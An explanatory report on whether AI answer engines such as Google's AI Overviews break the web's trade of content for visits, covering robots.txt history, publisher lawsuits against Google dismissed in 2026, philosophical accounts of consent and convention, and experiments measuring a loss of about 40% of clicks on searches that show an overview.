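# Do AI answer engines break the web's exchange of content for visits?

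## How did websites and search engines come to trade content for visits?

Since the 1990s, search engines have copied the pages of public websites, stored the copies, and shown short extracts to people who search. Most site owners have charged nothing for this. They get readers, because each extract has a link beside it that some people click. This report calls this practice the exchange. People disagree about whether it ever amounted to an agreement with duties on both sides.

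An AI answer engine also retrieves web pages, but a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) then writes an answer from several of them. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary links on a results page, and ChatGPT Search both work this way. The answer usually links to some of its sources, but users have little reason to follow the links if it settles their question. Site owners therefore fear that their pages will still be copied but people will stop visiting.

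### From crawl to click

A search engine looks up each query in a database that the company built beforehand. The web has no central register of pages, so the company finds them with a crawler, or bot. The crawler starts from a list of addresses, fetches a page, adds the links on it to the list, and repeats. According to Google's guide for site owners, its crawler, Googlebot, visits billions of pages, slows down when a server starts to return errors, and does not reach pages behind a login.

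The next step is indexing. Software analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups near-duplicate pages, picks one to represent each group, and stores the result. Many pages are never indexed, and Google does not guarantee that any page will be.

When a gardener types "why are my tomato leaves curling", the search engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them by estimated relevance, using hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device. Google does not accept payment for a higher rank, and it runs the advertisements on the page as a separate business.

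Under each link, the gardener sees a snippet, a short extract that helps people choose a result. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, the software selects the part of the page that best fits the search, so one page can have many different snippets. Site owners can also write their own summary, which Google uses if it describes the page better than the page's text does. For the tomato question, the snippet from a small gardening site might be two lines about heat and uneven watering.

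If the gardener clicks, the browser fetches the full page from the gardening site's server. That visit, called a referral, lets the site show advertisements, sell a subscription or sign the reader up for a newsletter. Sites that rely on volunteers, such as Wikipedia, hope that a few readers will become contributors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) argue in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* that even a modest drop in referrals can reduce advertising income and new subscriptions, and with them the incentive to write. The search company earns money from advertisements on the results page. Search advertising in the United States brought in $102.9 billion in 2024, nearly 40% of all internet advertising revenue there.

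Not every search led to a visit even under the old arrangement. Someone looking for a shop's opening hours could read them in the snippet and leave without clicking, which is called a zero-click search. Site owners accepted this because the visits they did get were worth having.

Hardie (2024) argues in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions* that website owners and search companies had a basically cooperative relationship, because owners wanted traffic and search companies needed pages. But they sometimes clashed. Hardie, who headed NASA's working group of webmasters in the mid-1990s, recalls that early search engines relied on the descriptions that owners attached to their own pages, and that owners soon wrote descriptions unrelated to the content. Search companies then stopped relying on the descriptions and indexed the content of the pages instead.

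### A text file for unwelcome robots

Crawlers also did damage. In 1993 and 1994, some swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly, and others strayed into pages where following a link had an effect, such as casting a vote, according to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994). Servers then were easy to overwhelm. When Martijn Koster, who worked at the British firm Nexor, tried 20 simultaneous requests on his own machine, it became very slow within minutes. A visiting robot crashed his server with 170 requests in a row the same week he described that test in *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995).

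Koster (1993), in *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, first asked anyone planning a robot to consider whether they really needed one, and recommended a pace of one document a minute rather than one a second. This advice did not let site owners refuse a visit. On 25 February 1994, Koster (1994), in *Important*, a message to the main mailing list for web developers, proposed a standard way for owners to mark the parts of a server that robots should leave alone. He called it a partial solution, and its attraction was that it required no changes to server or browser software. According to David Pierce's history *Robots.txt* (2024), the file was originally named RobotsNotWanted.txt. By the end of June, robot developers on a dedicated mailing list had agreed on a text and a shorter name. In July, Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, wrote that most robots in operation already used the standard or had promised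 to.

A robots.txt file sits at a fixed address on the site, where anyone can read it. Four lines are enough to do something useful:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Under these rules, GPTBot, the crawler of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, may fetch nothing, and every other bot may fetch anything except addresses that begin with /drafts/. The single slash covers the whole site because every address on it begins with a slash, and the asterisk stands for any bot that the file does not name.

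A bot that finds a group of lines under its own name in robots.txt follows that group and ignores the one under the asterisk. An owner who rewrote the second line to close only /archive/ would therefore open /drafts/ to GPTBot, probably by accident. If an "allow" line and a "disallow" line both fit an address, the longer match wins. If no line fits, or the site has no robots.txt, the bot may fetch the page, so the system is opt-out.

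For 25 years the robots exclusion protocol rested on an informal text that developers interpreted in slightly different ways. Google then worked with Koster and others on a full specification and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet technical standards. By then about half a billion websites relied on the protocol, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) came out in September 2022 as RFC 9309. It kept the 1994 rules and filled in gaps. For instance, a crawler must treat the whole site as closed if a server error keeps it from reading the file.

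Compliance with robots.txt remained voluntary. The 1994 text had conceded that nobody enforced it, and Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A site owner who needs to block access has to use a real control, such as a password. Listing a secret folder in robots.txt makes its location public.

In 1995 Koster credited "considerable public pressure" for robots.txt working as well as it did, which was plausible when robot authors were few and read the same mailing list. Hardie adds that site owners could also block a crawler's network addresses or feed it garbage, and that some cases might interest a regulator. A search company with a bad name among site owners also risked losing the pages it depended on, but that risk only matters to a crawler's operator who needs the owners' goodwill.

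### Listed, but on what terms?

robots.txt governs fetching. It leaves open what a search engine does with a page after the fetch, and a second set of controls, which web developers introduced in 1996, deals with that. Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025) describes them as instructions that travel with the page itself, either in its code or, for files such as PDFs, in the message that the server sends along with the file. "noindex" keeps a page out of search results. "nosnippet" lets the link appear without any text extract beneath it, and a related setting, "max-snippet", caps the extract at a number of characters that the owner chooses.

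These controls work only if the crawler can read them. If robots.txt bars the crawler from a page, the crawler never finds the "noindex" inside, and the bare address may still turn up in results because other sites link to it. An owner who wants to keep a page out of the results therefore has to let the crawler in. According to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, "nosnippet" also stops Google from using the page's text as direct input to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, its conversational search page, so an owner who refuses AI answers this way gives up the ordinary snippet too.

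### The quarrels over extracts

Newspapers objected most to snippets. A casual reader may want only the headline and two lines of a news story, in which case the newspaper pays for the reporting but another site gets the reader. Google News, which gathers headlines, extracts and links from many outlets, became the main target. Google argued that it showed stories to people who would otherwise never see them, and publishers replied that showing the gist cost them traffic and revenue (eWeek, *What's at Stake in Google News' Exit From Spain's Web Content Market*). American publishers were still complaining in 2020, when their trade body, the News Media Alliance (2020), asked Congress to let them negotiate collectively with Google and to look for ways to get them paid.

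Both arguments can be true. An aggregator sends some people to stories they would not have found otherwise, but gives others enough information that they don't visit the newspaper as they would have. Economists call the first a market expansion effect and the second a substitution effect. Only data can show which is larger, and three disputes provided some because extracts or listings suddenly disappeared in each.

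In January 2010 Google removed Associated Press articles from Google News after licensing talks broke down, while Yahoo! News kept them. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content aggregation by platforms*, compared the two services. After the removal, Google News users became less likely to read about a story in depth elsewhere, especially at outlets that differed most in kind or quality. The agency's extracts had been leading people to read further, and the loss that Chiou and Tucker measured fell on publishers outside the dispute.

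Spain provided a cleaner test when Google closed Google News there in December 2014, after a new law obliged aggregators to pay for linking to news. Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, compared the change in visits to Spanish outlets with the change in France and Italy, where the service continued. This method, called difference in differences, removes trends in news readership shared by all three countries. Daily visits to Spanish outlets fell by 8% to 14%. The sample was fairly broad. Copyright Evidence's *Calzada and Gil (2016)*, a catalogue entry on an early draft, lists 151 domains, 50 of them Spanish. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a separate study of the closure by Susan Athey and colleagues, who also found that Spanish publishers lost traffic.

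The German dispute, in the autumn of the same year, was about the extracts themselves. Publishers there had won a law that let them charge for press extracts, and Google responded by showing only headlines for those that insisted on this right. Axel Springer, one of the largest publishers, held out for about two weeks on several of its sites. It then reported that visits from Google's search results had fallen by about 40% and visits from Google News by about 80%, and it let Google show the extracts again without charge. These figures count only visits that came through Google, so total readership fell by less. Springer also had a reason to publish a large number, because it was accusing Google of overwhelming market power at the time.

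Spain is also stronger evidence than Germany because every publisher there left Google News on the same day. In Germany, Springer lost its extracts while competitors kept theirs, so some of its missing readers presumably clicked on a rival. A publisher could therefore rationally want to be listed even if the whole trade would do better without the aggregator. In Spain no listed rival remained to receive those clicks, yet visits still fell. The evidence therefore favours Google's argument that short extracts with a link brought publishers more readers than they took.

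### What an AI answer engine does differently

That finding does not automatically apply to AI answers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that an aggregator mostly sends people to pages, whereas an AI Overview can give them what they were looking for on the spot, as in the example of the curling tomato leaves.

The gardener types the same question. The software may first turn it into several narrower searches, such as one on the causes of leaf curl and another on the symptoms of plant viruses. It runs these against an index, much as an ordinary search engine would, and collects the most relevant passages from perhaps a dozen pages. It then gives a language model the passages and the question, with an instruction to answer from the passages. The model writes a few paragraphs that name heat and uneven watering as the usual causes and explain how to tell them from a virus and what to do.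 The software adds links to some of the pages, and the gardener reads the answer and goes outside to water the tomatoes.

The small gardening site supplied the part of the answer about watering, but its server recorded only a crawler's visit, possibly weeks earlier. A search snippet would have shown the gardener two lines from that one site, and the gardener would probably have had to click for the remedy. The AI answer combines the useful parts of several pages, so the gardener gets the remedy without visiting any of them.

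The format reached ordinary searchers quickly. Google, which handles about 90% of the world's searches, added AI Overviews to its default search page in the United States in May 2024 and had extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025. It has since placed ads in them, so it can earn money from a search even when the user doesn't visit another website.

Behind AI answers stand three kinds of bot, and a site owner who wants to refuse one may have good reason to admit another.

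A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collects text from which a company builds its models. This text shapes the model's internal numbers, and the finished model can then answer the tomato question without looking anything up. The answer is unlikely to send a visitor to any particular page, because it draws on patterns from an enormous body of text and has no source to link to. Hardie sees this as a reversal of the old relationship, in which search engines brought attention to content, because generative models do not bring attention to the origins of their data.

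Search crawlers, such as Google's Googlebot, build an index of web pages. A search engine can list an indexed page as an ordinary result, link to it in an AI answer or use its text to write that answer, and at least some of these uses can send the site a visitor. Site owners can use robots.txt to set rules for each bot by name, but not for each purpose. An owner who wants to allow search but refuse AI therefore has to know what each bot is for, and Hardie notes that this method fails when a company uses one crawler for both. Googlebot, for example, supplies the index behind both Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews.

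A user-triggered fetcher collects a page only when someone's question calls for it. OpenAI's is ChatGPT-User, which collects an article if the gardener pastes in its address and asks for a summary. Blocking the bot can lead to false answers. The Verge, an American technology publication, blocked ChatGPT's browsing through its robots.txt. When its editor, Nilay Patel, asked ChatGPT to summarise one of his articles, GPT-4o invented a summary full of false details, according to Willison in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*.

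Search engines could fetch pages on demand as early as 1994. WebCrawler kept an index but could also explore the live web in response to a query, as its creator, Brian Pinkerton, explained in *Finding What People Want* (1994). This worried Koster a year later. He reasoned that a robot building a public index puts load on servers but benefits everyone, while a robot on one person's computer puts load on them for that person alone, and there might be a very large number of such people. He compared the personal robot to someone who wants a book and has the Yellow Pages to hand, but walks into every shop in the area to ask for it.

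## Was there ever an agreement, and did websites consent to it?

While the exchange benefited both sides, nobody had to decide what kind of arrangement it was. AI answers have made that question matter, because a site owner who accuses Google of breaking a bargain has to say what Google had committed to do. People use "bargain" to mean at least four different things.

| Reading | What it amounts to | What would break it |
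|---|---|---|
| Contract | Google promised visits in return for pages | Google fails to deliver the visits it promised |
| Implied licence | Owners permitted copying by leaving their pages open | Google copies for a purpose outside the permission, or after the owner withdraws it |
| Convention | Each side kept to a pattern because it expected the other to | One side drops the pattern while the other still relies on it |
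| Norm of fair exchange | Each side owes the other a reasonable return | One side goes on taking while the return shrinks out of proportion |

A search engine could stay within its permission to copy and still treat publishers unfairly, so answering the question under one reading of "agreement" doesn't answer it under the others. Publishers would gain the most from a contract, and they have already argued in court that something like one existed.

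### The deal that nobody could produce

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026), the company's lawyers described the old arrangement as "a simple deal" in which publishers let Google crawl their pages and Google sent them readers. They argued that Google now sends readers only to publishers that also let it use their articles, without payment, to train AI models and write AI answers.

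Both companies alleged an antitrust violation called coercive reciprocal dealing. Suppose a railway runs the only line out of a valley and will carry a mine's coal only if the mine also sells it coal below the market price. The railway is using its power as a seller of transport to get a better deal as a buyer of coal. Penske alleges that Google has that kind of power over access to readers and uses it to get articles for free. The publishers also alleged tying, where a seller requires customers who want one product to take another. The railway would be tying if it carried the mine's coal only on the condition that the mine also rent its warehouse.

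Google replied that it had never promised to deliver traffic and cannot make users click. Penske answered that Google's duty was to show links in a way that in practice leads people to click, and that years of trading pages for readers amounted to a mutual understanding.

On 30 September 2026 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled two years earlier that Google unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, dismissed both suits against Google. He held that the publishers had pleaded only an "expectation" that Google would send them traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). The publishers had alleged no negotiated terms, commitments or communications showing mutual agreement (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*). Mehta also rejected the argument that a "historical course of dealing" implied an agreement (The A.V. Club,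 *Judge tosses out antitrust lawsuits against Google*).

People do make contracts without words. A diner who orders soup owes the restaurant for it even if nobody mentioned payment. But the diner can find the price on the menu, and the restaurant would not have served the soup without expecting payment. Websites had no similar way to find out how many visits they would get in return for a page. Google ranked pages as it liked and told site owners that it did not guarantee to index any of them. If this was a contract, Google promised most sites nothing specific, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

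The tying claim failed because the publishers had not shown two separate products, according to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), an article on a Japanese media-industry site. In March, Mehta had dismissed a suit with a similar claim by two small newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle of Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi. In his *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he reasoned that tying requires a customer who buys two things, while publishers bought at most one, search traffic, and supplied news in return. He added that AI Overviews are part of Google Search, since it is hard to imagine people wanting one kind of search result without the rest. Gemini, Google's chatbot, may well be a separate product, but publishers don't buy it.

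The Helena publishers had also called themselves buyers of search traffic who gave news in exchange. Mehta found no written or oral agreement to make such an exchange. He wrote that, at most, news sites leave their pages open "in the hope that Google users will navigate there". He also quoted their description of themselves as "unwitting suppliers", emphasizing "unwitting", presumably because people can't agree to supply something without knowing that they are supplying it.

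In May 2026, Chegg and Penske told Mehta that their claims differed from Helena's "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026). Their briefs did argue for an agreement much more fully, but the outcome was the same.

Both rulings came before any trial. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss accepts the facts the plaintiffs allege and asks whether they would break the law if true. Mehta therefore heard no witnesses, and an appeals court reviewing either ruling would examine the legal question from scratch. Still, these plaintiffs had good lawyers and a strong incentive to find a promise, and they could not point to one. That counts heavily against reading the exchange as a contract, whatever happens to the antitrust claims.

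*Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that the web's central economic relationship "was never written down". A small exception favours Google. According to the Helena publishers, anyone who uses Google's Publisher Center or Search Console, the tools for managing how a site appears in search, must grant Google a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, sublicensable, royalty-free" licence to the content they submit.

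### Permission by silence

Most site owners never signed such an agreement, yet Google copies their pages every day. Copyright law normally requires permission for copying, unless an exception such as fair use applies. This permission is called a licence, and an American court can infer one from the owner's behaviour. An implied licence is much easier to establish than a contract, because it doesn't require anyone to have promised visits.

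The leading case is *Field v. Google*, which a federal court in Nevada decided in 2006. Blake Field, a lawyer, posted 51 of his writings on his website. Google indexed them and showed a "Cached" link beside each result, as it then did for most pages. The link opened Google's stored copy of the page. Field sued for copyright infringement and asked for $2.55 million.

Field had set up his robots.txt file to allow all robots because he wanted Google to list his site. He also knew that a "noarchive" instruction in a page's code would remove the "Cached" link, and he chose to leave it out. The judge concluded that Field had set out to manufacture a claim. Since Field knew how Google would use the pages and how to stop it, the judge treated his silence as permission. Google also won on other grounds, including fair use, so the outcome did not depend on the licence alone.

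Field's silence counted as permission for a use he knew about at the time. A newspaper that left its archive open in 2010 knew about indexing, snippets and cached copies. It could not have known about AI Overviews, which came to Google's main results page fourteen years later, so its choice in 2010 is hard to read as permission for them. A newspaper that still leaves its archive open does know about them, and on this point *Field* helps Google.

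But the opt-out has changed too. "noarchive" removed one link and left everything else about the listing alone, so Field could have used it at almost no cost. Refusing AI Overviews costs the owner the ordinary snippet or, if the owner blocks Googlebot, the whole listing. Silence is poor evidence of permission when speaking up costs that much. (A regulator's order in Britain has since led Google to offer publishers there a separate refusal.)

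The uses also differ. The cached page was a labeled copy of Field's page with a link to the current version, and people mostly needed it when the original was down. An AI answer can make the visit unnecessary even when the original is working.

Courts have not always treated a website's silence as consent. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), Meltwater, a monitoring service that copied news stories and sent extracts to paying subscribers, argued that news sites had given it permission if they did not block it through robots.txt. A federal judge in New York rejected this argument because it would make copyright owners responsible for preventing infringement, when the burden belongs on whoever does the copying. Meltwater's subscribers also rarely clicked through to the stories, which weakened its claim to be something like a search engine.

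So the licence reading probably covers the old exchange, but it gets weaker as the use of the content gets closer to a written answer. It also gives publishers less than they may think, because a licence stops an owner from suing over a use the owner allowed but does not oblige Google to send publishers any visitors.

### When does silence mean yes?

According to *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* (Tobitt, 2026), Mehta found that publishers had "voluntarily acceded" to a price of zero for crawling. Political philosophers have long debated whether people who never objected really consented. John Locke argued that anyone who lives in a country tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when his only alternative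 is to jump into the sea.

The American philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), worked out when silence does amount to consent. His example is a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have consented, because

- they know that the chairman is asking for their consent and that silence will count as a yes;
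- they have a definite period in which to object, and know when it ends;
- objecting is easy, since they need only speak up;
- objecting will not have extremely detrimental consequences for them.

If the chairman would fire anyone who objected, the same silence would tell him nothing.

Search before AI does fairly well on this test, at least for professional publishers. They knew that search engines copied their pages, and many paid staff to make those pages rank better. They also had more chance to object than people at a board meeting do, because a site could add two lines to its robots.txt file on any day and crawlers that obeyed the file would stay away from then on. In the 1990s, people whose pages were on someone else's server could not edit that file, but the page-level instructions introduced in 1996 largely solved this problem.

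For everyone else, the case for consent is weakest on awareness. The owner of the small gardening site may never have heard of robots.txt, and no search engine ever wrote to ask permission. Simmons's condition requires people to know that they are in a situation that calls for consent, and having a site that is easy to find doesn't prove that they knew. Many small owners would surely have agreed if asked, but Simmons's account depends on what they actually did.

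It is harder to judge how much a publisher would lose by refusing. The Helena publishers alleged that Google supplies 95% of the search traffic that reaches news sites. For Emmerich's papers, the next two search engines, DuckDuckGo and Brave, supplied 0.17% and 0.15%. Penske told the court that disappearing from Google's results would be "devastating". Axel Springer soon gave in after losing only its extracts. On these figures, a publisher that lives on advertising looks rather like Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea.

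One reply is that Google cannot list a page it hasn't read, so a publisher that refused indexing lost only the service that indexing made possible. Losing a benefit is different from suffering a penalty, and refusing to list a page is not much of a threat when listing it is impossible anyway. This reply seems right for ordinary search, but it would be less persuasive if Google had demanded something it did not need for the listing.

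Google ties AI answers to search listings, although for a quarter of a century it listed pages without writing answers from them and could still do so. A publisher that objects only to the answers therefore also has to give up something in ordinary search results. In Simmons's terms, publishers' silence about AI answers is much weaker consent than their silence about indexing, which was reasonably good consent.

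Even perfect consent by publishers would bind only the publishers, though. If Google owed them visits, the obligation has to come from somewhere else.

### Could a convention bind Google?

People often keep to arrangements they never agreed on. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got busy signals, so one had to call while the other waited. The town settled on the habit that the original caller rang back. People followed it without promising to, because they expected each other to follow it.

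Lewis built his definition from cases like this. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if nearly everyone keeps to it, everyone expects the others to, and everyone prefers to keep to it as long as the others do. There must also be another regularity that could have worked, such as the other person ringing back, and all of this must be common knowledge in the group.

robots.txt fits the definition very well. Any file name would have worked so long as site owners and robot authors used the same one. The trade of pages for visits fits less well. Publishers did leave their pages open because they expected visits. But did Google send visits because publishers left their pages open? Mostly it sent them because it had no other way to give searchers what they wanted. Mehta made a similar point when he wrote that the publishers' expectation described "simply how a general search engine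 works".

Once Google could write the answer itself, it had a reason to stop sending some of those visits even if every publisher kept its pages open. That makes the exchange look more like what Lewis called a social contract than a convention. Nobody gains by being the only one to depart from a convention, such as the one among Oberlin's callers. In a social contract, everyone prefers the practice to its collapse, but some might do better by breaking it while the others carry on. Google needs fresh pages and would suffer if they all disappeared, but until publishers respond, it can take a larger share of the benefit from each one.

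If the exchange was a convention, the complaint against Google would be about reliance. Publishers hired writers and built sites because they expected clicks, and Google let them do so, then changed the pattern while they still depended on it. Lewis thought that people usually ought to follow a convention when others reasonably expect them to and would be worse off if they didn't, so the complaint has some moral force. How much depends on how settled the pattern was. Google had changed its rankings many times, and it was putting direct answers above the links, in featured snippets, well before AI Overviews. Publishers could therefore reasonably expect some visits, but they could never count on getting as many as the year before.

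### Fairness without a promise

The remaining argument is fairness, which needs neither a promise nor a stable pattern. There is evidence that both sides talked about the exchange in these terms. Penske's lawyers attribute the phrase "fundamental fair exchange" to Google. The Helena opinion repeats a Google News product manager's remark about a balance between what Google gains from indexing and "the benefit we give to publishers in the form of traffic". Microsoft, which runs the rival search engine Bing, wrote in February 2026 that an "implicit value exchange" does not carry over neatly to AI.

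Such remarks don't create a legal duty, but they make it awkward for a company to say now that the traffic was merely a side effect that nobody should have counted on.

Google earned $146 billion from advertising in 2021 and paid publishers nothing for the pages in its index. That alone is little evidence that the exchange was unfair, because both sides can be better off even when one profits much more. Publishers got distribution that they would otherwise have had to pay for, and when Google News left Spain, publishers there lost visits.

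Licensing prices provide a better argument. According to Penske, companies without a search monopoly have paid as much as tens of millions of dollars to license publishers' content for AI products. Google pays nothing for similar uses. If publishers can charge companies they can realistically refuse, Google probably pays nothing partly because they can't realistically refuse it. But the big deals went to big publishers, and buyers may also have been paying to avoid copyright suits, so the small gardening site shouldn't expect much money. Google attributes any pressure that publishers feel to competition, and the German dispute over extracts suggests that this is partly true.

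Mehta did not rule on fairness as such. Penske had also claimed unjust enrichment, a doctrine under which someone who gains unfairly at another's expense may have to give the gain back, even without a contract. This claim comes closest to the fairness reading, but 久遠 reports that the state-law claims ended without the court examining them.

Mehta accepted that publishers were in trouble. He wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to them and mentioned journalists and educators "whose content Google takes and repurposes without compensation". But he thought that antitrust law was the wrong tool and that the matter was one for Congress or regulators. Jason Kint, who heads the American publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, replied that publishers had already raised the harm in the government's case against Google without success, and had then lost their own case.

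A court could reject the contract claim however many visits publishers had lost, because lost visits don't create a promise. But the fairness of the arrangement does depend on the size of the loss. If AI answers reduce publishers' visits by 2%, the complaint is a minor one about a changing market, but if publishers lose half their visits, Google is profiting from their work while helping to make it unprofitable.

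## How many visits do AI summaries in search results take from websites?

When Google puts an AI Overview on a results page, people click through to other websites about 40% less often than they would without it. Two randomized experiments agree on that figure, which is much better evidence than publishers or Google had in the first two years of their dispute. The loss to a whole website is smaller because Google shows overviews on fewer than half of searches, and most sites also get visitors in other ways. A site that gets a third of its visits from Google probably loses about 5% of its total visits to overviews. Sites that mostly answer factual questions probably lose more.

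### Hiding the overviews

Comparing searches that got an overview with searches that didn't is a poor way to measure the effect, because Google picks which searches get one. A question like "why are my tomato leaves curling" often gets an overview. Someone who types the name of a bank usually wants the bank's website and will click through to it regardless of what else is on the page. Google could measure the effect directly by turning overviews off for a random half of its users, but outside researchers can't.

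Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, got round this by changing the results page in the user's browser. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded their searches, the results and their clicks. In January 2026, 1,065 people entered the main study, and software assigned each of them at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

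- 396 people saw Google's results as usual, with an overview whenever Google showed one.
- 374 people saw the same pages without the overview. The extension moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to Google's AI Mode every time they searched.

The extension also recorded when it hid one of Google's overviews, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without an overview.

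They posted a draft in April 2026 and revised it in June. In the revised results, as Agarwal and Sen summarise them, an overview reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5%. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, people who saw an overview averaged 0.37 clicks per search, compared with 0.62 for people who didn't see one on searches that triggered it. The share of these searches that ended without a click was 73% with the overview and 54% without it. Clicks on advertisements stayed about the same, although people click so few of them that the experiment could have missed a small change.

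Several results support the comparison. On searches that would not have triggered an overview anyway, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. More than 95% of participants noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, people who now saw overviews clicked less than before, and people who no longer saw them clicked more. Only about 60% of participants kept the extension installed after the final payment, so this part of the study covers more willing participants, but it is hard to explain the reversal any other way.

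Nearly all the lost clicks came from searches where the overview was at the top of the page, as it was more than 87% of the time. In the April draft, hiding the overview in that position raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Where Google had placed it lower, hiding it made no difference. The experiment doesn't show that moving the overview down the page would give websites their visits back, because Google chose the position and may put overviews lower on searches where people were going to click anyway.

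The website at the top of the ordinary results lost the most, getting about 12 clicks per 100 searches with an overview above it and 23 without one. The losses were mainly in informational searches, where people want to know something. Searches for a particular website and searches by people looking to buy showed no measurable change, but there were fewer of them, so small effects could have gone undetected.

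Participants who lost their overviews didn't seem to miss them. At the end, the groups with and without overviews both rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5, and their scores for the quality of information and the ease of finding it were nearly identical. In the podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told Seufert that people might have forgotten a small gain in convenience by the time they answered the survey. The survey could detect a large difference, since people in the AI Mode group gave much lower scores, so overviews probably made no big difference to how people felt about searching. A few seconds saved per search could still add up to a lot of time across billions of searches.

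All participants used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the experiment gives no figure for phones. They were also people who take online surveys for money, though the researchers required signs of ordinary browsing and dropped 19 who worked on Google's search-rating programme. In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, their advance plan for the study, Agarwal and Sen (2026) aimed for about 1,500 people. The sample fell short of that, but this matters little for the main result, because they had estimated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points, and the zero-click rate changed by 19 points.

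*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that a later randomized experiment by a second team, Wang and colleagues (2026), also found a loss of about 40% of clicks on searches where an overview appears. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one browser extension or one group of volunteers.

### What Pew saw in people's browsing

Before the experiments, the most quoted figures came from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew followed the web browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025, with their consent. The panel made 68,879 different Google searches. People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to a results page without an overview and on 8% of visits to a page with one. They clicked a source inside the overview on 1%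 of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to a page with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to a page without one.

Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that overviews caused the difference, because overviews were not assigned to searches at random. Longer searches, questions, and searches with both a noun and a verb were more likely to produce an overview. People who type full questions may want a quick fact and be less likely to click whatever Google shows them. The researchers adjusted for these features and for differences between panelists, and the gap remained, but they could only adjust for what they had measured. They collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the month was over, so some people probably saw a different page from the one in the data. Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

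The later experiment helps show how serious the first problem was. If searches that trigger overviews attract few clicks anyway, people whose overviews the extension hid should also have clicked less on those searches. In the April draft, these people averaged 0.61 clicks on searches that would have triggered an overview and 0.66 on searches that would not. Because the difference was so small without overviews, the overviews probably caused most of the gap Pew found, although Pew's data could not prove it.

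The links inside overviews don't make up for the loss. In the experiment they accounted for about 8% of all clicks. Pew's 1% is lower because it is a share of visits to results pages rather than of clicks. On pages with an overview, Pew recorded one click on a source in the overview for every eight on an ordinary result, so the two studies roughly agree.

### From one search to a thousand

To get from lost clicks per search to lost visits overall, one has to know how often overviews appear. In the April draft they appeared on 42% of searches, and people made 0.38 clicks on those searches instead of 0.61. Out of 1,000 searches, then, 420 had an overview, and each of these lost 0.23 of a click on average:

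420 × 0.23 ≈ 97 lost clicks

Without overviews, the same 1,000 searches would have produced about 620 clicks, so websites as a whole lost about 16% of their unpaid clicks from Google. The June revision gives a slightly larger loss, just over 100 clicks per 1,000 searches. A site that gets a third of its visits from Google loses 16% of that third, which is the 5% given near the start of the section.

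The result depends heavily on the share of searches that show an overview, and estimates of that share vary widely. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches on Google over 40 days in the spring of 2026 and got an overview on only 13.7% of them.

| Source | Period | Searches counted | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | All Google searches by 900 US adults | 18% |
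| Agarwal and Sen | January to February 2026 | Desktop searches by 770 US participants | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | Trending US searches | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | Trending US searches that were questions | 64.7% |
| Similarweb, cited by Liu | Mid-2026 | US searches | 43% |

The figure for trending searches is low mostly because of the kinds of searches that trend. Few of them were questions, and non-questions got an overview only 9.5% of the time. Google also says it holds back overviews on sensitive and rapidly changing topics, and trending searches include a lot of news. The figures from ordinary people's searches are more useful for estimating the total loss, and they point to a little over 40% in the United States.

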